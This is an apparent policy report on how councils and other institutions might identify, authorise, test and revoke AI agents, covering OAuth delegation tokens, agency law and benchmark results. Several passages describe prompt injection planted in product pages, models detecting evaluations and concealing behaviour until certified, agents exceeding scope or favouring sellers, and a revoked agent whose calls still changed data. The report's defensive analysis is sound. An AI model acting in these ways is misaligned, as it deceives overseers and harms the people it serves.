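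Anyone can read a council's guidance without giving a name, and someone looking up how to report an employer or get help with debt may badly want to stay anonymous. If agents had to prove whom they acted for on every page, people who rely on agents would be the first to lose this freedom. An institution can avoid most of the harm by asking for less identification when less is at stake. A bakery's agent, for example, could read the rules without identifying anyone and name the bakery only when it applied.

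Tracking is harder to prevent. Meunier and Major discourage operators from tying a key to an individual or keeping the same key for too long. Under their system, an agent from a company with a million customers reveals only that one of them has visited. But if the bakery owner runs a free program from her own domain, she is the only person behind that address, and every service she visits can recognise her. Changing the key doesn't help, since the address stays the same. A companion draft, *HTTP Signature-Key Header* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026), includes an option for pseudonymous keys that an agent sends with its request. She could use a new one for each service, but then she would build no record.

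*Selective disclosure* lets an agent prove one fact without revealing others. An issuer checks several facts about the bakery, such as its name, address and insurance. It scrambles each fact with its own random number into a short code, then signs the list of codes. To prove that the bakery has insurance, the agent sends the signed list, the insurance statement and its random number. The council repeats the scrambling and finds the matching code in the list, but can't recover the name or address from the other codes. Two services could still compare records and notice the same signed list, so the issuer would have to supply many single-use lists or use more advanced cryptography that avoids showing the same signature twice.

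Compulsory identification would also give power to the firms that issue and check credentials. Web Bot Auth partly limits this power, because anyone with a website can publish a key without asking permission. But a small council would probably rely on a large security company's list of trusted agents, and a developer missing from the list would gain little from a valid signature. Otsuka and colleagues note the risk of a "two-tiered web" in the OpenID Foundation's proposals for agents, presumably one open to approved agents and closed to others.

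A service that checks identities may have its own reasons for turning agents away. Amazon's spokesperson told Bloomberg that shopping agents should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. If agents identify themselves, Amazon can more easily refuse those of a competitor. Constantin reports that Amazon also objects to agents bypassing the personalised parts of its shopping pages, which is not a security concern.

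A company that expects a website to refuse its agent has a good reason to hide the agent. A public office could remove much of that reason by promising to accept declared agents on published terms and to explain any refusal, as the White House must when it denies a press pass. A public office arguably has a stronger duty to do this than Amazon does, because Amazon's customers can shop elsewhere, while only one council can license the bakery owner's tables.

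## Tracing an action to the person or organisation behind it

A signed request can show the council which company's service sent an application, but not whether the bakery's owner wanted it sent. To establish that, the council needs evidence of the delegation chain from the owner through her agent to the agent that draws the plan. It also needs to know whether the law will treat those agents' actions as the bakery's own.

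### A token for the drawing agent

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguish two ways for a program to act for someone. Under *impersonation*, the service can't tell the program from the person. The bakery's agent impersonates the owner when it logs in with her password. Under *delegation*, the program keeps its own identity, and the service can see who is acting and for whom.

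Their standard, an extension of OAuth, supports delegation through several parties. Suppose the drawing agent uploads its plan to the portal itself, and the council relies on a login service that checks users and issues tokens. The process could go like this:

1. The owner logs in and approves a grant. Her agent may submit one application, upload a plan, buy a street map and pay the fee, spending no more than £500 in total, until 6 p.m. on Friday.
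2. The login service records the grant in a signed token and gives it to her agent.
3. The drawing agent sends the bakery's agent a token that proves its own identity.
4. The bakery's agent sends both tokens to the login service and asks for a new one that will let the drawing agent upload a plan and buy a map for up to £40.
5. The login service checks both tokens, decides whether to allow the handover, and signs the new token.
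6. The drawing agent receives the new token and presents it to the portal with the plan.

Slightly simplified, the new token contains this:

```
{
  "sub":   "the bakery",
  "aud":   "the council's portal",
  "scope": "upload-plan, buy-map-up-to-£40",
  "exp":   "Friday 18:00",
  "act": {
    "sub": "the drawing agent",
    "act": { "sub": "the bakery's agent" }
  }
}
```

The first line names the subject, the party for whom the agents act. The "aud" line names the audience, the service that should accept the token. The outer "act" field names the current actor, and the one nested inside it names the previous actor. If the drawing agent brought in a third agent, the outer field would name that agent, and the entries for the other two would each move one level inwards.

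The portal checks the login service's signature on the token, the token's audience and expiry time, and then whether its scope covers uploading a plan. It should also make the sender prove that it is the drawing agent, for example with a signed request, because otherwise anyone who stole the token could use it. The owner only clicked a button and signed nothing herself, so the council has to trust the login service's record of what she approved and who handed the work to whom.

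Jones and colleagues treat the earlier actors as information only, and services must not base access decisions on them. If the council had blocked the bakery's agent for sending bad plans, the portal could read that agent's name in the token but could not reject the upload for that reason. The login service would have to refuse the handover in step 5 instead. A token can also name in advance who may take over, but the owner could not name a drawing company she has never heard of.

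The nested list is also hard to rely on when a chain crosses several companies. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard has no common rules for preserving or checking the chain from one exchange to the next. It proposes six ways of doing so, some of which show a service only part of the chain. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the more basic problem that existing specifications don't describe delegated actors consistently. Both documents are working drafts.

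### Authority can only shrink

In a safe chain, nobody can pass on more authority than they have. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the sets of actions that successive grants permit, and T₁, T₂ and so on are the times when the grants expire, then for a chain of *n* grants:

effective scope = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

effective expiry = the earliest of T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

The symbol ∩ means the items that appear in both sets. An agent may therefore do something only if every grant in the chain allows it, and its authority ends as soon as any of those grants ends.

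Suppose the bakery's agent is careless in step 4 and asks for more than the drawing agent needs.

| Grant | Permitted actions | Spending limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner to her agent | Submit application, upload plan, buy map, pay fee | £500 | Friday, 6 p.m. |
| Her agent to the drawing agent | Upload plan, buy map, view tax account | £40 | Sunday, 6 p.m. |
| Effective authority of the drawing agent | Upload plan, buy map | £40 | Friday, 6 p.m. |

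The drawing agent can't view the bakery's tax account, because the owner never gave her own agent that power. The £40 limit stands, since an agent may pass on less power than it has. The drawing agent doesn't get the extra two days, because the owner's grant ends on Friday.

The token-exchange standard doesn't enforce this rule. A login service may issue a narrower token but doesn't have to, and the new token's expiry need not depend on the old one's. Other designs build the rule into the token itself. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how cryptographic *attenuation* stops an agent from expanding permissions when it passes them on. In one common design, anyone who holds a token can add a restriction to it. The holder's software calculates a new signature from the restriction and the old signature, then discards the old one. The next holder can't recover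 the old signature from the new one, so it can't remove the restriction.

Enforcing a spending limit also requires a running total of the amounts granted. Suppose the bakery's agent hires two drawing agents and allows each £300. Both grants are below the owner's £500 limit, but together they come to £600. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that sets the money aside before it issues a single-use credential for the payment. The protocol would reserve £300 for the first drawing agent and refuse the second agent's request because only £200 remained.

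Combinations of actions cause a similar problem. An agent might need to open its owner's insurance certificate and to send emails, but the owner wouldn't want it to email the certificate to a stranger. The survey describes a system, Bounded Agents, that keeps a history of each session and can reject forbidden combinations. None of this helps if the access the owner first grants is too broad.

### A grant the owner signs

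*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which the agent's owner signs the grant of authority herself. The design adds two tokens to the ID token that a login service already issues to show who has logged in. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe what it can do. The owner signs the other, a delegation token, which contains the grant's scope, its expiry time and a hash of each of the other two tokens. The hashes tie the grant to one owner and one agent, so nobody can attach it to a different agent. An app on the owner's phone would presumably hold her key and sign when she tapped "approve".

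The council would check that the login service confirms the identities of the owner and the agent, that the hashes match, and that the owner's signature covers the scope. If the owner later denied approving the application, the council would have both her signature and the login service's record.

The agent-ID token can also inform a service of an agent's limits. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose text-only agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to use the whole record, but the agent can't process a specialist's video assessment. It makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If a token had disclosed the limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

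The owner's request for "permission for four tables" is much vaguer than a list of permissions. South and colleagues suggest having a language model translate such instructions into precise rules for the user to review. The rules would mainly restrict resources, such as files, accounts and websites, because ordinary software can enforce those limits even if someone has tricked the agent. For example, a ban on opening the tax account is easy to enforce, but it is much harder to write a rule against drawing a plan that annoys the neighbours.

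When one agent hires another, the second would reply with exactly what it understands it may do. The drawing agent might reply that it will read four measurements, buy one map and upload one plan. The owner or her agent would approve that reply, and it would go into the log.

South and colleagues acknowledge that a user may miss a mistake in the translated rules, and that an attacker might trick the model into writing rules that are too generous. They leave measuring how reliably models translate to later research. They also acknowledge that the login service would learn which sites an agent visits, unless it used a different pseudonym for each site or the agent carried credentials that sites could check without contacting the login service.

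### Companies and the officers who act for them

The bakery owner can delegate her own authority because she is the business. A company can act only through people, so a council that receives a company's token also needs to know whether the person who approved it had the authority to. An employee in the marketing department might have a valid login but no right to commit the company to anything.

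The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a code that identifies a company or other organisation in financial reporting. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees it and promotes a digital version, the verifiable LEI (vLEI). GLEIF approves issuers, which give companies signed credentials containing their LEIs. With a company's authorisation, the issuer then gives named officers credentials stating their roles. An officer can use this credential to sign a grant for an agent. The council would check the signatures from the agent back through the officer, the company and the issuer to GLEIF.

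In *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity*, Kech (2026) argues that companies should adopt this system now because research on identifying the underlying AI models isn't ready for production. Kech is GLEIF's chief executive, so he has an interest in the system's success. His main example for agents, Agent-Anchor, lets a customer check during a call whether a voice agent belongs to the company it claims to represent. Kech describes it as a prototype, and it was a runner-up in GLEIF's own hackathon in December 2025. The system would be of limited use to the council for now, since few small bakeries have an LEI.

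An officer's title doesn't show exactly what they may approve. A finance director might be allowed to sign a £50,000 contract but need the board's consent for a £5 million one. *Provable Authority* proposes checking each act against the organisation's up-to-date record of who may approve what, using the same record for employees and agents. A company that kept its record carefully could stop an agent from relying on authority granted by an officer who left last month. Many companies would first have to write such a record.

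### Actual and apparent authority

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They propose their own registry and software to fill the gap. Courts already use the law of agency to handle the same problem among people. Judges often follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which summarises the American version of that law.

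Under the Restatement, an agent has *actual authority* when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the action. If the bakery owner tells an employee to apply for four tables, the employee has actual authority to do so. The employee may bring in someone else to help only if authorised to, and is responsible to the owner for that person's conduct.

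*Apparent authority* protects outsiders by binding a principal when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority and the belief goes back to something the principal did. It can outlast the principal's decision to withdraw the authority. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* gives the example of *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917). Edison's company sent a man to hire singers for recitals that compared live voices with its records. He was supposed to make their pay depend on each recital's revenue, but he promised them unconditional fees, as was normal in the music business. The court held the company to his promise because the singers had no reason to suspect this limit on his authority.

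In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), which DeMott also discusses, the outsider, CSX, lost. A man emailed CSX from an address at Recovery Express's domain, offering to buy old railway cars. CSX let him take the cars, and his cheque for about $116,000 bounced. The court ruled that Recovery Express didn't have to pay. A company email address shows some connection with the company, but if that were enough to confer authority, any employee with an address, even the night watchman, could bind the company to a contract.

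A council should be equally careful with an agent's signed request. The key directory on a company's website links the agent to the company, much as the email address did, but doesn't show that the agent may commit anyone to anything. A token with a stated scope is much better evidence of authority. If an owner tells her agent in a chat window never to ask for more than four tables, she has set a limit like Edison's, which the council can't see. She should put the limit in the token if she wants the council to respect it.

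### Programs as instruments

Agency law doesn't apply directly to the bakery's software. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another under the other's control. A program isn't a person and can't agree to anything. DeMott, the Restatement's chief drafter, compares a so-called electronic agent to a typewriter or a fax machine, an instrument of whoever uses it.

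Treating software as a tool makes its owner liable in more cases than treating it as an employee would. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for what an employee does on a "frolic" unconnected with the job. DeMott argues that a user has no such excuse when a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its user nor its designer expected. Unlike the software, the companies in the chain are legal persons, so they can be legal agents. The software company could be the bakery owner's agent if it had agreed to act on her behalf and under her control, but an ordinary subscription may not amount to such an agreement.

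Some scholars would rather treat sophisticated programs as legal agents, partly so that users could disown acts beyond the program's authority. The obvious objection is that the council would then have to find out what the owner had told her software. Delegation tokens weaken this objection because the council can read the limits directly. South and colleagues similarly argue that verifiable grants would reduce outsiders' need to rely on appearances.

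Legislation has mostly followed the tool view. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which 49 US states have adopted, covers business, commercial and governmental dealings between parties that have agreed to deal electronically. It attributes an electronic record to a person if the record was that person's act, which, under the official comments, includes an act of the person's "electronic agent". A security procedure can help prove the link, so a delegation token would be useful evidence. If the bakery were in Massachusetts, the state's version of the act, Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, would let her agent make a contract with a supplier's agent even if no human knew about it. The 1999 comments also discuss the possibility of programs that learn from experience and rewrite their own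 instructions, and suggest that courts could adapt the definition of an electronic agent to them.

In 2024 UNCITRAL, the UN body that works to harmonise countries' trade laws, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected. According to the guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the text, a court might consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the bakery's agent, those factors mostly favour attribution to the owner, though the software company controls many of the settings. The Model Law applies only to contracts, so it wouldn't govern her permit application, and it leaves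 compensation to other law.

In a case that South and colleagues describe, Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot on its website had told a customer. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

### A valid token for an unwanted order

Suppose the council approves the four tables, and the owner tells her agent to "get some nice chairs for outside". Her token lets it spend up to £2,000 on furniture by Friday. She has room for 16 chairs, but the agent orders 40 for £1,900. The token is valid and the order is within its scope, but she didn't want 40 chairs.

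If the agent misread a vague instruction, the order is still hers under both the American act and Article 7. The American act gives some relief to an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and gets no chance to correct it. That doesn't help an owner whose own agent made the mistake.

Article 8 of the Model Law, which countries can choose to adopt, covers such cases. It stops the seller from relying on the order if the owner could not reasonably have expected it *and* the seller knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. The owner has a fair argument on the first condition, since 40 chairs are far too many for four tables. But the seller sees only a business buying chairs, so the second condition probably isn't met. If the agent had written "for our four tables" on the order, the seller might have been expected to notice the mistake.

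The second condition matters even more when someone has manipulated the agent. Suppose the seller hid an instruction in its product page telling visiting agents to order 40. The seller could not enforce the order, because it knew the owner didn't expect this. If a stranger had put the same instruction in a customer review, an innocent seller might be entitled to its £1,900. UNCITRAL's guide confirms that Article 8 covers interference by third parties, but both conditions still apply. The owner could also rely on her country's ordinary law of mistake, which the Model Law leaves in place.

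Article 8 protects her only if the parties haven't agreed otherwise. A large seller could therefore use its standard terms to put all the risk of unexpected orders on the customer, much as Robinhood does with trading agents. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that businesses could use instead, though the European Law Institute hasn't yet approved them.

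An agent may also place an unwelcome order because it is serving someone else's interests. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have studied vague instructions but given too little attention to loyalty and to the outsiders an agent deals with. Under the Restatement, a human agent buying for the owner would breach a duty to her by secretly taking a commission from the chair seller. A shopping agent might favour sellers that pay its operator while keeping every order within the token's scope. The program owes the owner no duty of loyalty. Its operator may owe her one, depending on their contract and on whether the operator is legally her agent.

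Tying the owner's approval to the details of a transaction would prevent many of these mistakes. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses a signed mandate containing a hash of the transaction's contents. If the owner had signed for 16 chairs at £700, an order for 40 would fail the check. But this only works if she reads what she signs, and requests to approve every small purchase would soon cause consent fatigue.

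A public office needs this kind of approval only for acts with serious consequences. If the bakery's agent applied for twelve tables instead of four, the owner could withdraw the application and start again, losing some time and perhaps the fee. An agent's decision to drop an appeal would be harder to undo, because the other side might already have acted on it. Before accepting that decision, the court could contact the person directly and ask whether she meant to drop the appeal. The council could also text the bakery's owner the number of tables and the hours, which she could check in a few seconds.

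## Testing whether an agent is fit to be admitted

A council may know which agent sent an application and on whose authority, and still receive a plan that leaves no room for a wheelchair. Lawyers take a bar exam before appearing in court, and European trading firms test an algorithm outside the live market before using it. Agents could also take an entry test, but it would be easy to overrate the result.

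### What to test

To test the bakery's agent, the council could set up a copy of its portal and invent a few hundred shops. In some trials, an assessor would measure the agent's competence at the procedure by checking whether its plan leaves 2 metres for pedestrians and whether it notices that tables extending past the shopfront need the neighbours' written permission.

Others would test whether the agent stays within its scope. An agent that exceeded its scope by reading the bakery's tax records would fail, even if it then submitted a perfect application.

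Testing whether the agent tells the institution the truth needs separate trials. The pretend owner could tell the agent to overstate the width of the footway, or could withhold a measurement to see whether the agent asks for it or makes one up. Unlike an official reading a finished form, the assessor would know the true measurement and could see whether the agent refused to lie.

An assessor could test resistance to prompt injection by planting instructions to visiting agents in a street-map website. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which tests agents against attacks, also includes a simulated law office with 200 ordinary tasks. Ordinary tasks are useful because an agent could resist every attack by refusing all work. However, the platform marks these tasks by checking for a substantial piece of work containing certain keywords, so a brief that used the right words but got the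 law wrong could pass.

### Recent results

Some of the most detailed results come from legal work. For *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), US attorneys wrote 413 research questions, each with a list of points that a correct answer must contain. Thirteen models had web and case-law search and up to three hours per question. An answer passed only if it made every required point and its cited sources were verified. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of questions, though it earned 85.4% of the available marks. In 4.3% of all runs, the answer made every required point but cited a web address that was invalid or led to the wrong authority. A language model marked the answers and agreed with a panel of three attorneys about as often as the attorneys agreed with one another.

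Newer models score higher. By 5 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard in Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) with 55.8%, against 43.8% for Opus 4.8. Scores also vary by subject, with a top score of 69.7% on administrative and regulatory questions and 45.5% on family law.

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, created a benchmark in which agents prepare finished documents from a set of files. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), the best agent met 96.3% of the requirements but completed only 27.1% of the 120 tasks without missing any. Small error rates add up in long documents. An agent with a 95% chance of meeting each of 30 independent requirements would meet all 30 only 21% of the time.

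Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* also checks truthfulness, giving no credit for a document containing a false statement that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 came first with 20.8%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met slightly more of the requirements (96.0% against 94.4%), so an institution that tested only for completeness would have preferred it. But it averaged 1.68 such false statements per task, against 0.03 for Astra for Law.

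Tax returns are closer to the bakery's form. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 51 returns that accountants had written. With web search, GPT-6 got 66% of them exactly right. The model then turned the tax forms into an ordinary program and corrected it against a separate set of worked returns. The finished program got all 51 right. Such a program is also much easier to test than a model, because its output doesn't vary from run to run. A public office could therefore make agents more reliable by publishing its own rules as a program for them to use.

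An agent with a good average score can still be inconsistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task. Reliability had improved only slightly over that period, although the models had become much more capable, and many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. They also looked for unauthorised changes and skipped identity checks at a simulated airline service desk, and found far fewer of them with the newest models. The test needed repair because earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. A council that used an equally faulty answer key would turn good agents away.

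Few tests resemble the work of a public office. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort more than 1,300 papers and found only eight benchmarks that covered a connected process specific to the public sector. Only 1.9% of papers reported any measure of fairness between groups. For court hearings, *LegalWorld* (2026) takes agents through a simulated lawsuit. Two models scored between 0.53 and 0.65 on courtroom skills, presumably out of 1. Nobody has established what score would show that an agent is fit to appear before a judge.

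### What a clean test proves

Suppose an agent completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Bad filings in 10,000 at that rate |
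|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2,590 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,390 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. An agent with 300 clean trials might never make a mistake, but the test can't rule out 100 bad filings in every 10,000. By the same formula, the tax program's perfect score on 51 returns is consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.7%. Even a low rate matters when an agent takes many actions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that an agent with a failure rate of 0.5% would fail five times on average in 1,000 unattended actions and would have a 99.3% chance of failing at least once.

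The calculation also assumes that the agent takes the test once. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If its developer may take the test 20 times and submit only the best result, the chance of submitting one with no failures rises to 63%. An assessor should therefore fix the number of trials in advance and publish every attempt.

### When the test is unlike the job

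The 3/n rule applies only to work like the trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers the testing of robots, warns that such bounds don't show how a system will cope with changed conditions. If the council's 300 trials all used the same straight pavement with different shop names, they would reveal little about corner sites. If only ten involved applicants who wrote in Polish, the bound for those applicants would be 26%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that a failure rate measured while people review an agent's work is not the rate without review. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns against treating a statistical certificate as an unconditional promise of safety, because the certificate relies on assumptions that an audit doesn't test.

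Random trials are especially weak evidence about whether an agent will resist planted instructions, because attackers can keep trying. If an attack works 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who finds wording that works reliably can then use it against every copy of the agent.

A model may also recognise that it is taking a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) mixed transcripts of tests with transcripts of real use and asked models to tell them apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. That model is now well over a year old, and newer ones may be better at recognising tests. A copied portal full of invented bakeries would contain many clues that it was a test.

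Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An agent could also behave differently under test, even if nobody planned it, because its training rewarded careful behaviour in situations that looked like tests. Deliberate concealment is worse, because an attacker who can stay inactive until certification can defeat any entry test unless checks continue afterwards, as Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*.

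The best remedy is probably to check real applications. After admitting an agent, the council could pick some of its applications at random and have an official measure the pavement. Because these are real applications, they wouldn't look like a test to the agent. If 300 randomly chosen applications were sound, the 3/n rule would apply to the agent's actual work over that period. The council would first have to admit the agent on a small scale and accept some bad filings while it collected the evidence.

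### What a certificate would cover

A certificate that names only a model is nearly useless. In Drozdov and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 42.9% of questions correctly with its research tools and 8.7% without them. A certificate for the bakery's agent would need to specify:

- the version of the model
- the operator's instructions to it
- its tools and permissions
- whether a person approves its work before it submits anything
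- the procedure it was tested on, such as pavement licences in a particular council's area.

The council would also have to know that the agent submitting an application matches the certificate. Developers often publish a model card, a document describing a model's training, intended use and test results. Otsuka and colleagues point out that nothing in a model card proves that the deployed model is the one it describes. The operator could sign a statement with each application giving the model's version and a hash of the agent's instructions and tool list, which the portal could compare with the certificate. But the operator could still lie, or might not know that the developer had changed the model.

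Changing any item on the list should trigger a new test, even if the change is meant as an improvement. On Vals AI's legal research leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.1%, but the later GPT-6 Sol scored only 28.9%. Without a new test, an operator that upgraded automatically would have kept its certificate even though its agent had become much worse at legal research. A change to the council's form or to the law should also trigger a new test. Certificates should expire after a fixed period too, perhaps a year, in case a change goes unreported.

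Retesting everything after every small update would be expensive, so an assessor could begin with a shorter test. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes three results: pass, fail and inconclusive. In its example, an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time. After 50 trials, its true success rate could still be as low as 79%, so the result is inconclusive. The assessor could then run more trials while the council limited how many applications the agent could send.

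### Who should run the test

The institution has reason to run the trials itself, because it knows its own procedure and has to deal with bad filings. Running them needn't cost much. The leading agent in Artificial Analysis's legal test cost $7.33 per task, so 300 tasks would cost about $2,200. Writing good trials is far more expensive. Each question in Legal Research Bench took about four hours of attorneys' time, so 300 would take about 1,200 hours. Few councils could afford that, but a national body could write the trials once and keep them secret.

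Developers can test more cheaply than others and know about updates first, but they also want their products to pass. If a developer reports a failure rate of 0% without giving the number of trials, the council learns very little, since there might have been only 20.

The European Union's AI Act nevertheless relies mainly on developers to assess their own systems in this field. It treats as *high-risk* the AI systems that courts use to research facts and law or apply the law to a case, and those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. It makes exceptions for narrow or preparatory tasks. A provider, usually the developer, must manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and make the system suitably accurate and secure. It must then check that the system meets these requirements, a step called a *conformity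 assessment*. For courts and public services, the provider does this without an outside assessor. It must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", broadly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, they will not serve as an entry test for outsiders' agents. The justice category covers AI used by a judge or on a judge's behalf, and the public services category covers the office's system for deciding on a benefit. Neither covers an agent that writes a litigant's argument or acts for a benefit applicant.

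A licensed assessor would be more independent than the developer, but would usually depend on fees from the companies it tests. An assessor that failed too many agents could lose customers to a more lenient one. A public body could reduce this pressure by assigning assessors itself and supplying the secret trials.

Private certification already exists. Companies can pay a certification body to audit them against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. That certificate covers how a company manages its AI work and doesn't show whether a particular agent can complete a council's form. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, has a standard for agents, AIUC-1, and links certification to insurance. AIUC has a commercial interest in persuading institutions to require its certificate, since every company that wanted access would then be a potential customer.

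Insurance gives insurers a financial reason to test agents properly, because an insurer that approves careless agents has to pay the resulting claims. But this applies only to losses the policy covers. An agent's bad plan that injures a pedestrian may lead to a large claim, but if the agent sends 100 bad plans and officials spend an hour correcting each, the council pays for that time and probably claims nothing. An insurer might therefore accept an agent that a council would not. Insurers may also refuse to cover AI agents at all. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A council that used insurance as its entry test would therefore have to read the policy as well as the certificate, to check which losses are covered.

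## Suspending an agent and withdrawing its authority

People use words like "revoke" and "switch off" for at least four different acts, and each can leave something active. For example, the bakery's owner notices that her agent is ordering far too many chairs and presses "stop" in the software company's app. The program ends, but its token may work for another hour, an order may be queued, and the drawing agent still holds its own token.

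| Act | Who can do it | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the process | The owner or the operator | The program's next steps | Queued tasks, unexpired tokens, other agents it hired |
| Cancelling a credential | The login service that issued it | New requests that use it, once services find out | Work that services have already accepted |
| Ending the grant | The owner | The agent's authority to act for her | Her liability to sellers who have not heard |
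| Barring the operator | The council | All the operator's agents at that council | The operator's business elsewhere, or its return under a new name |

Suspending an agent or withdrawing its authority should not delete its record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes four states for an agent (registered, active, suspended and retired), so that an institution can end the agent's access and still keep the evidence of what it did. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that users should be able to end an agent's authority without closing their own account, and that this should also stop any pending automated work.

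### Expiry, lists, checks and signals

If the owner ends her grant at 3 p.m., every service that accepts the agent's token has to stop accepting it. The simplest method is to wait for the token to expire. To continue, the agent must then request a new one from the login service, which refuses.

The number of actions an agent can still take after suspension is at most its speed multiplied by the time left on its token. At five actions a second, a token with an hour left allows 5 × 3,600 = 18,000 further actions, and one with five minutes left allows 1,500. But an agent with five-minute tokens must renew them twelve times an hour, and if the login service fails for longer than five minutes, every agent that relies on it stops.

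Limits on what a token permits can matter more than when it expires. If a token allows one application and up to £500 of spending, the agent could send 18,000 requests in the hour before the token expires, but it couldn't submit a second application or spend more than £500.

The login service can also publish a signed list of cancelled tokens, which other services download at intervals. A service that downloads the list every ten minutes could accept up to 3,000 further actions from the same agent. More frequent downloads reduce that number but create more traffic.

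A service can instead check the token with the login service before every action. Then only the few actions that have already passed the check can still go through after the token is revoked, but the agent now generates 18,000 queries an hour. The service's operator must also decide what happens when the login service doesn't respond. If the service accepts the action, anyone who can disable the login service can keep a revoked agent running. If it refuses, an outage on the filing deadline shuts out every honest applicant who uses an agent.

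With pushed signals, the login service sends a message to the other services as soon as someone cancels a token. If the message arrives in two seconds, the agent can take about ten more actions in that time. A service that misses the message will keep accepting the token until it expires, so pushed signals work best when combined with short expiry times.

### A revocation that arrives but has no effect

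*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) argues that systems often report too early that a revocation has succeeded. It studies *gateways*, programs that control which requests reach a tool. Gateways often store past permissions to save time, so each one has to be notified of a revocation.

The paper divides a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The issuer queues a message about it.
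3. A receiving server acknowledges the message.
4. That server checks and stores the message.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the agent and confirms this.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a fixed observation period.

A server may receive a revocation message but fail to pass it to a gateway. Up to the fourth stage, this case looks identical to one in which the server does pass the message on. An observer who sees only those stages can't tell whether the agent still has access, so Liu and colleagues conclude that a revocation is complete only after the last two stages.

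The test used 16 cloud servers, including eight gateways and two receiving servers that each passed messages to four of the gateways. After each revocation came 225 calls, each of which would create a file or add a row to a database if a gateway let it through. The faulty condition blocked only the link between one receiving server and its four gateways, and that server still acknowledged and stored every revocation.

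In each of the 30 faulty rounds, 112 of the 225 calls took effect, and these were exactly the calls assigned to the four gateways that had not received the message. No calls took effect when the link worked or after the researchers restored it. A second set of 16 servers gave the same results. The failure rate of almost 50% results from how the researchers divided the calls among the gateways, and they don't estimate how often such faults happen in practice.

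Another test used a live agent, built on gpt-4.1-mini, that chose its own next steps. The researchers revoked its access after its first call. Across 20 runs where the gateways enforced the revocation, it made 31 further calls, all of which failed. Across 20 runs where the revocation message went no further than the receiving server, it made 344 further calls, and 145 of them changed a file or database. The agent rarely completed its tasks, so a more capable one might have done more damage.

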